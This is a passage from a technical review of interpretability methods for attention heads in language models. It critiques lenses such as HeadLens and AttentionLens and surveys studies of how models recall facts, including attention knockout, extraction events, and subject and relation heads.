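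Their alternative, HeadLens, works in two steps. First they fit one affine translator per layer to the whole attention update, the sum of that layer's 28 head outputs. The target is again the model's final distribution, through the frozen normalisation and unembedding. Then, with no further training, they put each head output through the translator of its layer:

$$\mathrm{HeadLens}(a^{h})=\mathrm{norm}(a^{h}A_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U$$

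(Feucht and colleagues also put a matrix in front of the logit lens, in a method called VerbalLens, but they do not fit it to the model's predictions.)

Che and colleagues compared HeadLens with per-head lenses, which they call AttentionLens, using 2,000 synthetic images of one to ten coloured polygons on a white background:

| | HeadLens | Per-head lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses trained | 28 | 784 |
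| Parameters in total | about 360 million | about 362 million |
| Training steps in total | 14,000 | 235,200 |
| Running time | 38 seconds | 2,385 seconds |
| Mean agreement with the model's top token | 0.157 | 0.405 |
| KL divergence from the model's output | 0 to 30 | nearly all below 3 |
| Best head's score divided by the mean | 5.8 | 2.8 |

HeadLens's output matches the model's less often, which Che and colleagues count in its favour. With per-head lenses, most heads in layers 14 to 27 seem able to give the model's answer, which can't be right if only 5.5% of heads matter. With HeadLens, a few heads in layer 26 stand out (L26H24, L26H25 and L26H26). The per-head lenses also rank these heads highly, but hundreds of others score almost as well. HeadLens is also about 60 times faster.

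### Does the comparison hold up?

The per-head lenses in this comparison differ from the original 2023 AttentionLens. They take a head's raw 128-entry vector, before the output matrix widens it to the residual stream's 3,584 entries. They learn their own map to that width, then decode with the frozen unembedding. The 2023 lens took the full-width head output and learned a map from that to the vocabulary. Che and colleagues' objection that AttentionLens bypasses the output matrix therefore fits their variant better than the original.

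A variant like this was necessary because the original lens design would need 545 million parameters for each head of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or 427 billion in total, about 60 times the size of the model.

The substitution probably matters less than it seems. A matrix that widens a vector from 128 to 3,584 entries normally loses no information, although it can shrink some directions greatly. A lens trained freely on the widened vector can amplify them again. The 2023 lenses could therefore also recover information that the head barely writes, so the main criticism applies to them too.

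But the same algebra undermines part of the case for HeadLens. Che and colleagues describe its translator as a correction shared by all the heads in a layer. The 28 raw head vectors in a layer have 28 × 128 = 3,584 entries in total, which equals the width of the stream. This is why the two methods have almost the same number of parameters, and it also makes the layer's output matrix square. If that matrix is invertible, as such matrices usually are, choosing one translator for the layer is equivalent to choosing a separate map for each of the 28 heads, with only the constant $b_\ell$ shared between them.

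The main difference is the training target. HeadLens adds up the 28 translated outputs before comparing them with the model's answer, so only their sum has to match it. A per-head lens compares each translated output with the answer separately. HeadLens therefore resembles one regression with 28 variables, while the per-head method resembles 28 regressions with one variable each.

Suppose L26H25 carries the count clearly and another head in the layer carries a faint trace of it. A lens trained only on the second head will learn to amplify the trace, because that is its only source for the count. The layer's translator can already get the count from L26H25, so it gains little by amplifying the trace. This is an advantage of the translator, and it probably explains the sparse results better than the output matrix does. But if two heads always carry the same information, the fit determines only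 their combined contribution, as in any regression with correlated variables. The split between them depends on where training started and when it stopped.

The measures in the table are weaker than they look. The best-to-mean ratio is based on how many of a head's top ten tokens name colours or shapes, although the argument is about finding the heads that do the counting. The ratio also rewards sparseness for its own sake, so a lens that returned nonsense for every head but one would score extremely well. Agreement with the model needs a baseline. If the model always answers with a number from one to ten, a lens that always gives the most common of these answers will agree with it on at least 10% of the images, not far below HeadLens's average of 15.7%.

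Che and colleagues have better evidence in the patching results, which don't depend on any lens. The heads that stand out under HeadLens are in the same part of the network as those whose replacement changes the count most. They compare the two heatmaps by eye and don't calculate a correlation. They also leave out the plain unembedding, which needs no training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result comes from the translator.

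### The constant and the training images

HeadLens adds the constant $b_\ell$ to every head output, however small. Training fits this constant to the whole attention update, which occurs once per layer, but decoding adds it to each of the 28 heads separately. If a head writes almost nothing, the translated vector is almost exactly $b_\ell$. The normalisation then scales this vector up to standard size, and the head gets a confident list of tokens unrelated to its output.

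The toy model from the previous section illustrates this. Its token vectors were Italy (1, 1), Spain (1, −1), Rome (−1, 1) and bread (−1, −1), and its head output was (1.0, 1.2). If the translator only adds the constant (−0.5, −0.3) to the head output, the result is (0.5, 0.9), which decodes to Italy with probability 0.74. If the head output is a hundred times smaller, the result is (−0.490, −0.288), which decodes to bread, also with probability 0.74. Without the constant, the smaller output would still decode to Italy.

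Quiet heads in the same layer should therefore get nearly identical lists, and on counting images these lists might well contain a number. One result from Che and colleagues is consistent with this. For five of the 20 most important heads, the correct number is among the top ten tokens 10% of the time. An unchanging list with one number in it would score the same if the images had ten equally common counts. A list that changes could also score 10%, so the result isn't proof. Decoding a vector of zeros would settle the question, because it gives the list for $b_\ell$ alone. If a head's list matches that one, HeadLens has detected no contribution from the head.

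Applying a tuned lens to a single component has the same problem, arguably in a worse form, because the lens's constant term was fitted to the entire residual stream.

HeadLens is also limited by its training data. Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens on some 65 million tokens of varied text. Che and colleagues used 2,000 pictures of polygons, all with the same kind of question and a number as the answer. The residual stream has more than 2,000 dimensions, so even a perfect fit at the answer position would leave much of the translator undetermined. The translator starts as the identity, and training should change it little in directions that are absent from the activations for these pictures. On a question about the Colosseum, HeadLens trained this way might behave roughly like the logit lens, or it might push the decoded tokens towards numbers.

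This may not matter for a study of counting, but it means that the 38 seconds of running time produced a decoder for only one task. Sakarvadia and colleagues had already guessed that the training data strongly affects what a lens learns, and planned to match the lens's training data to the model's.

### Information in a head and information the model uses

Che and colleagues say the advantage of HeadLens is that it measures a head's causal contribution, whereas AttentionLens measures whether information exists in the head. The distinction is important, but HeadLens doesn't fully measure causal contribution.

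A head might attend to "Colosseum" and copy something about its spelling. Its output differs between "Colosseum" and "Eiffel Tower", so the output identifies the landmark even if no later component uses it that way. A lens trained on enough prompts can learn to map one output to "Italy" and the other to "France". It will then decode "Italy" from a head that has nothing to do with countries, because the lens itself has learned where the Colosseum is.

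Belrose and colleagues partly defend trained lenses on the grounds that the training target is the model's own prediction rather than the true answer, so training doesn't reward a lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned. This argument is reasonable for a whole layer's stream but much weaker for a single head, because the model's prediction also depends on all the other heads and the MLP layers. For example, the model can associate the Colosseum with Italy even if the head being decoded contributed nothing to that association.

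HeadLens passes the head output through the output matrix, which excludes information that the head has but does not write. Later layers may still ignore or cancel what the head writes. The translator also approximates those later layers and is trained to match their final result, so it can decode an answer that the model has not yet computed. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* for tuned lenses, which can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations.

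The same work shows that two lenses can fit the model about equally well and still decode different tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained two kinds of lens on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, one with a full matrix and one with a product of two thinner matrices that has the same number of parameters. Their average KL divergences from the model's output were nearly identical, at 0.543 and 0.539, but the lenses gave the same top token only 79% of the time, averaged over layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues did not evaluate lenses on raw head vectors, but there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement there. A top token from one trained lens is therefore weak evidence unless a different lens also gives that token.

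Belrose and colleagues used causal basis extraction to test directly whether the model uses what the lens reads. They found the directions in the stream that most influence the lens's output, removed them from the model's own stream and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They also checked whether a change to the stream moves the lens's distribution and the model's in the same way. The directions that mattered most to the tuned lens tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model as well. Sakarvadia and colleagues wanted to run this test on their lenses. For a single head, it would mean removing the relevant direction from only that head's output while the rest of the model runs as usual.

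Such tests are necessary because the components where a lens detects something may not be the best places to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues used trained lenses to look for toxic tokens in six kinds of component of an 8-billion-parameter model, then subtracted a toxicity direction at each. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity under the lenses, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxic text the most. MLP inputs scored high, and subtracting it there made the text more toxic. The rank correlation between detected toxicity and the effect of the intervention was −0.43. With only six kinds of component, this is not strong evidence of a negative relationship, but it doesn't support assuming a positive one.

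Training can also use a target other than the model's final prediction. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It trains one encoder per head, which turns the head's raw vector into a long list of features, most of them zero on any given image. A joint decoder then uses these features to reconstruct what the whole attention layer writes to the stream. Because the target is the layer's own output, training does not push any head's features to match the model's final answer. However, the features are not vocabulary tokens and have no names, so researchers still have to work out what each one represents.

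## Do attention layers write the answer when a model recalls a fact?

GPT-2 completes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". An attention layer could fetch "Apple" from the words "Beats Music", or it could fetch only the subject's identity, which an MLP layer would then use to look up the owner. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) decoded the updates of both kinds of layer and found that attention layers usually write the answer. This study underlies much of what *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) calls the "canonical picture" of factual recall.

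The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of facts that each have a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an attribute ("Apple"). Geva and colleagues used the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They kept only the prompts each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. The attribute is the single token the model predicts, so for "Washington" it may be just "Wash".

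### Attention knockout

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it at chosen places shows which routes the prediction depends on. Attention knockout does this inside the softmax. If $s_j$ is the score for how well the query at the last position matches the key at position $j$, the attention weights become

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j+M_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i+M_i}}$$

where $M_j$ is minus infinity for a blocked position and zero for every other position. The last position then receives nothing directly from the blocked tokens. The remaining weights still add up to one, so each head attends more to whatever it can still reach.

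Geva and colleagues applied this to all heads in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved the window up through the model and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later.

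Most of the subject information comes from the subject's last token, the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. GPT-2 usually still made the same prediction if the prompt's last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject. If the only subject token it could attend to was a different one, the probability of that prediction typically fell by at least half.

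Some of the 60% drop probably has little to do with facts. Blocking the first token of a prompt hurts both models substantially whatever the token is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%, and the order of the two stages stayed the same.

Knockout also misses indirect routes. The token "owned" can attend to "Beats Music" in an early layer and pass that information on, even if the last position can no longer attend to the subject. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and say it is why they block several layers at once. Doing so reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

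### Subject enrichment

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last subject token to see what the subject's vector contains by the time the last position attends to it. In layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens for "Joe Montana" include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

To measure this over many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject, split them into tokens and dropped common words and short fragments. This left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject on average for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that are in this set. At the last subject token, it rises through the layers to nearly 50%. The embeddings of the subject's tokens can't account for this, since their average has a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2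 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment and attribute it mainly to the early MLP layers. They set the MLP or attention updates of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%.

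Part of the rise could come from the lens, which is a poor approximation in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole trend, because the rate also increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. A more basic limitation is that the rate measures association rather than knowledge. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two would count as attributes if any of the Wikipedia paragraphs about him mentioned them.

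### Extraction events

The central experiment decodes what each attention layer adds at the last position. For layer $\ell$, the update is the sum of its head outputs, and its top token is

$$t^{\ell}=\arg\max_{w}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{\ell,h}\Big)\cdot u_w$$

If this token is the same as the model's final prediction, Geva and colleagues count an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of queries with an event in at least one layer. They repeated the measurement with knockout, and applied the same test to the MLP updates:

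| Updates decoded | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, everything outside the subject blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, everything blocked except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Attention, everything blocked except the first token | 0% | 0% |
| MLP, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

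In GPT-2, an average of 2.15 attention layers per query have an event. These are also the layers where blocking the subject does the most damage, so the decoding and knockout results support each other. The zeros in the table show that attention updates don't decode to the answer by default.

Surprisingly, 30.2% of GPT-2's queries still have an event when the last position can't attend to the subject. This may be due to leakage, and some prompts may also not require the model to recall anything about the subject. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the second possibility for another set of CounterFact prompts that researchers had chosen because GPT-2 answers them correctly. A small model gets many of its correct answers on easy prompts, and it may get some of these right from the relation alone.

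Attention layers do more than copy the top token from the subject's vector. For every extraction event, Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's vector and looked up the answer's rank. The average rank was 999.5, whereas the answer's rank in the attention update is 1 by definition.

A subject's vector can have a high attributes rate even when the needed answer isn't among the tokens counted. The answer's average rank of about 1,000 is within the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, but far outside the 50 tokens that the attributes rate considers. A few very large ranks could raise this average considerably, so the typical answer may be much closer to the top.

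Extraction depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests their vectors are ready for use much earlier.

### What the extraction rate leaves out

An extraction event depends only on which token the layer's update ranks first, not on how much the update adds to that token's logit. An attention update that ranks "Apple" first counts whether it adds 5 or 0.01 to the logit. An MLP update could raise "Apple" more than any attention update does and still not count, if it raises another token more. So the figures of 68.2% for attention and 31.3% for MLPs don't measure how much each contributes to the answer. Measuring that would require direct logit attribution.

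Between 22% and 29% of GPT-2's queries have no event in any layer. The figure is a range because Geva and colleagues report that an MLP layer but no attention layer had an event in 10.2% of cases, without making clear whether that is a percentage of all queries or only of those with an MLP event. The model still answers the queries with no event correctly, presumably by adding up several updates that each favour some other token.

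### From a layer to its heads

The 68.2% figure is for whole attention layers. Each attention layer in this GPT-2 has 25 heads, and the experiment decodes only their sum, which can have a different top token from every head in it. In the toy model from the section on logit attribution, one head drew on both the subject and the relation. Suppose instead that one head writes the subject part and another in the same layer writes the relation part. The first gives "Italy" and "Rome" 0.6 logits each, and the second gives "Italy" and "Spain" 0.5 each. "Italy" is then the layer's top token with 1.1 logits, so the layer's update counts as an extraction event, although neither head singles out "Italy". A head can also decode to the right answer in a layer without an extraction event, if the other heads outweigh it.

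Geva and colleagues studied single heads by examining their weights. For each extraction event, they projected the heads' OV matrices into the vocabulary and looked up the rows for the subject's tokens. In 30.2% of GPT-2's events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest entries for one of those tokens. For example, L37H3 maps "iPod" to "Apple", the answer for the subject "iPod Classic". (GPT-2's extraction rate with the subject blocked is also 30.2%, by coincidence.)

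In GPT-2, these matches are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Each of seven heads accounts for the answer in at least 10% of queries. Geva and colleagues call these seven "knowledge hubs" because their matrices contain hundreds of associations across many relations. For example, L43H25 links "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Chicago" with "Illinois", and L36H20 links "Korea" with "Seoul".

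These matches show that some of the necessary associations are in the heads' weights, which matters because researchers had commonly located factual knowledge in the MLPs. Like any reading of the weights, the matches don't show that a particular head wrote the answer on a given prompt, and another head in the layer might have supplied most of the update. With 25 heads, ten entries per row and a three-token subject, the answer also has up to 750 places to appear. Comparing these layers with layers that had no extraction event would show how many of the matches are incidental.

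Geva and colleagues point out that the check starts from bare embeddings rather than enriched vectors, so it can also miss heads. This may be why most events have no matching head. Some matches look more like guesses from a name than stored facts. L44H16 maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which is right for the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would be wrong for many other people with "van" in their names. L31H9 links "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish".

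Later work suggests that the task is spread across heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, found that most heads contribute moderately, both to promoting answers and to suppressing tokens. Popovič and Färber trained classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expresses, using the vectors at the position just before the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 91.1% with separate head outputs and 86.8% with the combined attention state. Some distinctions between relations are thus harder to recover after the model adds the head outputs together. But a classifier can use information that the model doesn't use, and this one identifies the relation rather than the answer.

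### Tests on newer models

In the closest replication, *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.2-3B to study why models recall facts less well in languages other than English. They repeated the knockout and extraction measurements, but counted only the first layer whose update matches the answer, so that later repetitions would not inflate the totals. On English prompts, the attention update in layer 15 stands out. On prompts in other languages, the same layer extracts the correct English answer less often.

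The two stages are less distinct here than in GPT-2, since blocking the subject and blocking the relation both impair recall in layers 10 to 20. The logit lens still shows the relation appearing before the answer. In layer 16, a word for the relation is the top token on 43.3% of English prompts, while correct answers become most common around layer 21. For "The official religion in Thailand is", one would expect the stream at the last position to decode to "religion" before "Buddhism".

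Lu and colleagues also identified important heads by activation patching. Different heads matter for different relations, such as the original language of a book and the biological class of an animal. For each relation, they ablated the five heads that mattered most in English while the model answered in other languages. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions the model had answered correctly before ablation. These results are better evidence for the role of single heads than matches in an OV matrix, although they don't show what those heads write.

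Information also moves from the subject to the last position in Mamba, a type of language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted knockout to Mamba and found that blocking information from the subject in the later middle layers again made the correct answer less likely. The pattern may therefore have more to do with the task than with attention heads.

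The finding that early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation has less support from later work. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found this pattern in most of the GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in some DeepSeek models derived from them, blocking early attention layers at the last subject token also caused a large drop in related tokens. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

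The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Early attention also gathers the parts of a name at its last token, so without it the vector at "Music" might not contain "Beats". Recall would then fail no matter where the model stores the fact. Another test by Choe and colleagues is evidence against the conclusion. Disrupting the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced recovery of the answer by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. They argue that information gets around a disrupted attention layer by other routes, which is possible. Their experiments concern how the model builds the subject's vector, and don't establish whether attention later extracts the answer from it.

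Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how much processing the subject needs. They froze the subject at one layer by copying its vectors from that layer into all later ones, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. GPT-2's attributes rate keeps rising long after the equivalent depth. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but a subject's vector may contain the information needed to answer well before the logit lens can show it.

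Hochman and colleagues also found that several layers are usually necessary and that the model can often skip others in between. For more than 80% of the facts, they found an alternative set of layers that also produced the answer. They don't know whether the model uses these alternatives in ordinary runs. If it does, experiments that remove a few layers could understate those layers' role in enrichment.

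An attention layer can also write a wrong answer that the model goes on to give, so extraction isn't a sign that an answer is true. Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured attention's contribution from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B, and found that it was large in the middle layers both for correct answers and for one group of hallucinated ones.

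The account also covers only facts that the model learned in training. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested facts stated in the prompt, such as "My dog's name is Pepper". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking the last position's attention to "dog" made no difference to the answer. Blocking its attention to "Pepper" in layers 23 to 27 removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Here the model reads the answer from the place where the prompt states it, and the subject's vector contains no copy of it.

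## What does each head contribute to a recalled fact?

An attention layer's update can rank "Italy" first even if none of its heads does. Chughtai and colleagues measured each head's contribution by applying direct logit attribution (DLA) to the heads of Pythia-2.8B at the last position of the prompt. They split each score into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. Many of the important heads promoted a whole list of loosely suitable words. The right answer ranks first because it is on several of these lists.

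### Prompts and comparison words

Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small dataset of prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as "plays the sport of" and "has the primary macronutrient of". They report 106 prompts, although their counts for the ten relations add up to 93. They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and it usually came first. They tried to avoid answers that a model could copy from the subject's name, and answers with close synonyms, such as "football" and "soccer". This left mostly sports, countries, cities and other well-defined categories.

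For each prompt, they also used GPT-4 to suggest candidates for two sets of comparison words, then filtered the candidates by hand. The set $S$ contains other facts about the subject, and $R$ contains other answers that would fit the relation. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", $S$ includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", and $R$ includes "tennis", "golf" and "football". These sets help distinguish two heads that add the same amount to "basketball" when one also raises "Lakers" and the other also raises "tennis".

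They sorted the heads by a ratio, averaged over all prompts with the same relation:

$$\rho(h)=\frac{\text{mean DLA on the right answer from subject tokens}}{\text{mean DLA on the right answer from relation tokens}}$$

A head with a ratio above 10 is a subject head, one with a ratio below 1/10 is a relation head, and anything in between is a mixed head. Chughtai and colleagues admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A head's type depends on the relation, so the same head can be a subject head for countries and a different type for sports.

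Among the ten highest-scoring heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. For sports, the top ten were two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for countries they were four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. All three types also appeared in shorter checks on GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2), GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

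### Subject heads

Passing a subject's real stream vector through a head's OV matrix, as in the earlier Colosseum example, shows what the head can extract. These are some of the top tokens for three heads (a dash means that no token got more than 1%):

| Subject | L22H17 | L21H9 | L17H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA, basket | basketball, shooting, shoot | USA, America, Chicago |
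| David Beckham | – | soccer, football | London, UK, England |
| Roger Federer | court, final, serve | tennis | Switzerland, Swiss, global |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, Britain, London |

L22H17 extracts "basketball" but no other sport. For Federer it gives "court" and "serve", which are tennis words, but not "tennis". L17H2 extracts many related facts about countries, including cities and currencies. L17H17 gives "Italy" for the Colosseum and "Indian" for the Taj Mahal, but "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because his surname is also a country's name. GPT-2's link from "van" to "Amsterdam" looks like a similar association based on a name.

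Subject heads promote their tokens even when the prompt is about a different fact. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds a significant amount to the logit for "basketball". This would explain some odd tokens near the top of the model's predictions, such as "quarterback" in fifth place for "Tom Brady plays the sport of" and "United States" in seventh for "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the".

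Chughtai and colleagues collected L21H9's strongest tokens over 10,000 CounterFact prompts and found "stock", "beer" and "gun" alongside "tennis" and "soccer". They describe the head's categories as hedonism, wealth, sport and violence, so "sports head" would be too narrow a name.

### Relation heads

A relation head promotes words that fit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head ranks "games" first and "roles" second. "Soccer" comes sixth, "tennis" ninth, "violin" 28th and "basketball" only 31st. The head seems to promote things that one can play. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top relation head's first four words are "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country". "England" comes fifth and "France" eleventh.

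Each relation head boosts some answers more than others, but these answers hardly change from subject to subject. Chughtai and colleagues also tested this by patching the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. For sports, the model did no worse on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer didn't fall on average, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. So these heads carry little information about the subject, including information that later components could use.

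L13H31 is a relation head for both sports and countries. Over the CounterFact prompts, its top tokens are "locations", "location", "places" and "cities". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it promotes sports because the name of a sport can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". If this guess is right, a head can help with a task for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Mixed heads

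L22H15, a mixed head, gives these scores on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

- The part from the subject puts "basketball" first with 0.397, followed by "football" with 0.354.
- The part from the relation puts "games" first with 1.082, followed by "basketball" with 1.026.
- The whole head puts "basketball" first with 1.427, followed by "games" with 1.354.

The relation tokens supply most of the score, but the subject tokens decide the order.

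The relation part sometimes contains information about the subject. L23H22 gives "Italy" a score of 0.960 from "The Colosseum" and 0.304 from "is in the country of", and "Italy" is the top token in both parts. This could be because earlier layers move subject information to the relation tokens. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues blocked every relation token except the last from attending to the subject. "Italy" then fell from first to sixteenth in the relation part of L23H22.

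Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer's rank in the relation part got worse in 11 and better in three. The average drop was 167 places, but nearly all of it comes from L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where the answer already ranked below 22,000th. Without this case, the average drop is nine places.

This leakage from subject to relation seems to matter more in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, L26H6 attends to the relation tokens, not the subject, yet it promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. L26H6 is a relation head by the ratio, but part of its output depends on subject information that earlier attention moved to the relation tokens.

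L26H8 shows that the boundaries between categories are fuzzy. Chughtai and colleagues class it as mixed, but on the Eiffel Tower prompt alone it would count as a subject head, because "France" gets 1.815 from the subject and 0.086 from the relation, a ratio of about 21. On the Taj Mahal prompt, it promotes "Paris" and "French" only weakly, with scores of about 0.2.

### The additive account

Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each independently raise the right answer's score. They must differ in which other tokens they raise. Their effects must overlap on the right answer, even if some of them rank another token first.

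On the Colosseum prompt, L26H8 gives "Rome" a higher score (1.206) than "Italy" (1.072), while L23H22 favours "Italy" (1.257) over "Rome" (0.938). Together they add 2.329 to "Italy" and 2.144 to "Rome", so their sum favours the correct answer, "Italy", even though L26H8 alone favours "Rome".

They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six. A model could memorise every multiple of six, or it could add one point if the number is even and one if it is divisible by three, then subtract 1.5. Neither test is enough alone, but the result is positive only for multiples of six.

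In a method like this, every relation head also raises the logits of wrong countries. Chughtai and colleagues argue that this does little harm. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so an answer boosted by several sources gets a much higher probability than candidates boosted by only one.

Across the dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the logit. At the last position, the direct contribution of the MLP layers resembles that of the relation heads. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output promotes Niger, Georgia, Zimbabwe and dozens of other places, without singling out France.

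Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits while leaving the rest of the run as it was. They measured the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Four of their eight relations show how uneven the results are:

| Relation | Loss before | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
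|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the right country. Without the relation heads, this falls below 2%. The outputs of those heads don't distinguish Italy from Spain, but without them the model is much less likely to name a country at all. This explains why removing relation heads can be so harmful even though swapping their outputs between subjects is harmless.

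Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any group significantly harms the model's performance. The table supports this for most entries, but less clearly for the subject heads on sports or the relation heads on macronutrients. For sports, the mixed heads probably supply most of the information about the player that the model needs.

### Addition or a query?

Geva and colleagues had proposed a more selective process, in which the last position takes in the relation first and can therefore query the subject's vector for the one attribute the prompt requires. In the additive account, the heads extract whatever they usually extract from that subject, and the relation contributes separately.

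The two accounts are closer than they sound. In these prompts the subject comes before the relation, so the vectors at the subject's tokens can't depend on the relation. The relation can change only how much attention a head pays to them. It can make L17H2 write more or less of its list for the Colosseum, but it can't make the head write "Italy" and leave out "Rome". A query can therefore select an attribute mainly by turning whole heads up or down, such as a country head up and a sports head down. (It can also shift a head's attention between the tokens of a long name.)

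Subject heads thus extract the same attributes for every relation largely because of how attention works. Separating the accounts requires checking whether the heads' attention to the subject changes with the relation. Chughtai and colleagues did this for several subject heads, using prompts about Michael Jordan. L22H17 attends to him strongly whatever the relation. L17H2 attends to him more when the requested attribute is a country or a city, as the query account predicts. The attention of some other heads varies without a clear pattern. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases like L17H2, all involving countries, and concluded that querying is relatively unimportant. Their published comparison covers one subject, so this conclusion needs wider testing.

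The removal experiment is stronger evidence for addition. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution to the logits raised the loss on the country prompts by 710%. If the relation only steered the heads that read the subject, the removal would have changed the loss little, because the steering would have continued. The relation may also steer those heads.

Wrong answers that rank near the top also support addition, but less strongly. On the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" could rank third under either account, because the same heads write "Rome" and "Italy". "Albania" ranking second is harder to explain without components that promote countries in general.

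Two other findings fit both accounts. Swapping relation heads' outputs between subjects leaves the relation unchanged, so any query based on those outputs would also stay the same. An extraction event is consistent with either one head selecting the answer or several heads overlapping on it.

A more direct test would replace the subject heads' attention weights with those from a prompt about the same subject but a different relation. If the model still answered correctly, its answer would not depend on the query.

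### Reading heads without the unembedding

All of the scores so far depend on the unembedding. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead interpret head outputs in GPT-2 XL by looking for other texts that would give the head nearly the same output and checking what those texts have in common. If a vector stays the same when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", but changes when the sentence is about someone else, the vector encodes only that the sentence is about John.

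For a head output $a$, they want the set of texts

$$B_{\epsilon}(a)=\{x : D(a^{h}(x),\,a)\le\epsilon\}$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors, and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. Nobody can try every possible text, so they trained a second language model to write texts that would produce a given head output. They then ran each text through GPT-2 XL and checked whether the head's output really was close enough. This guards against false members of the set, but the second model may miss some kinds of text that belong in it. The head output would then look more specific than it is.

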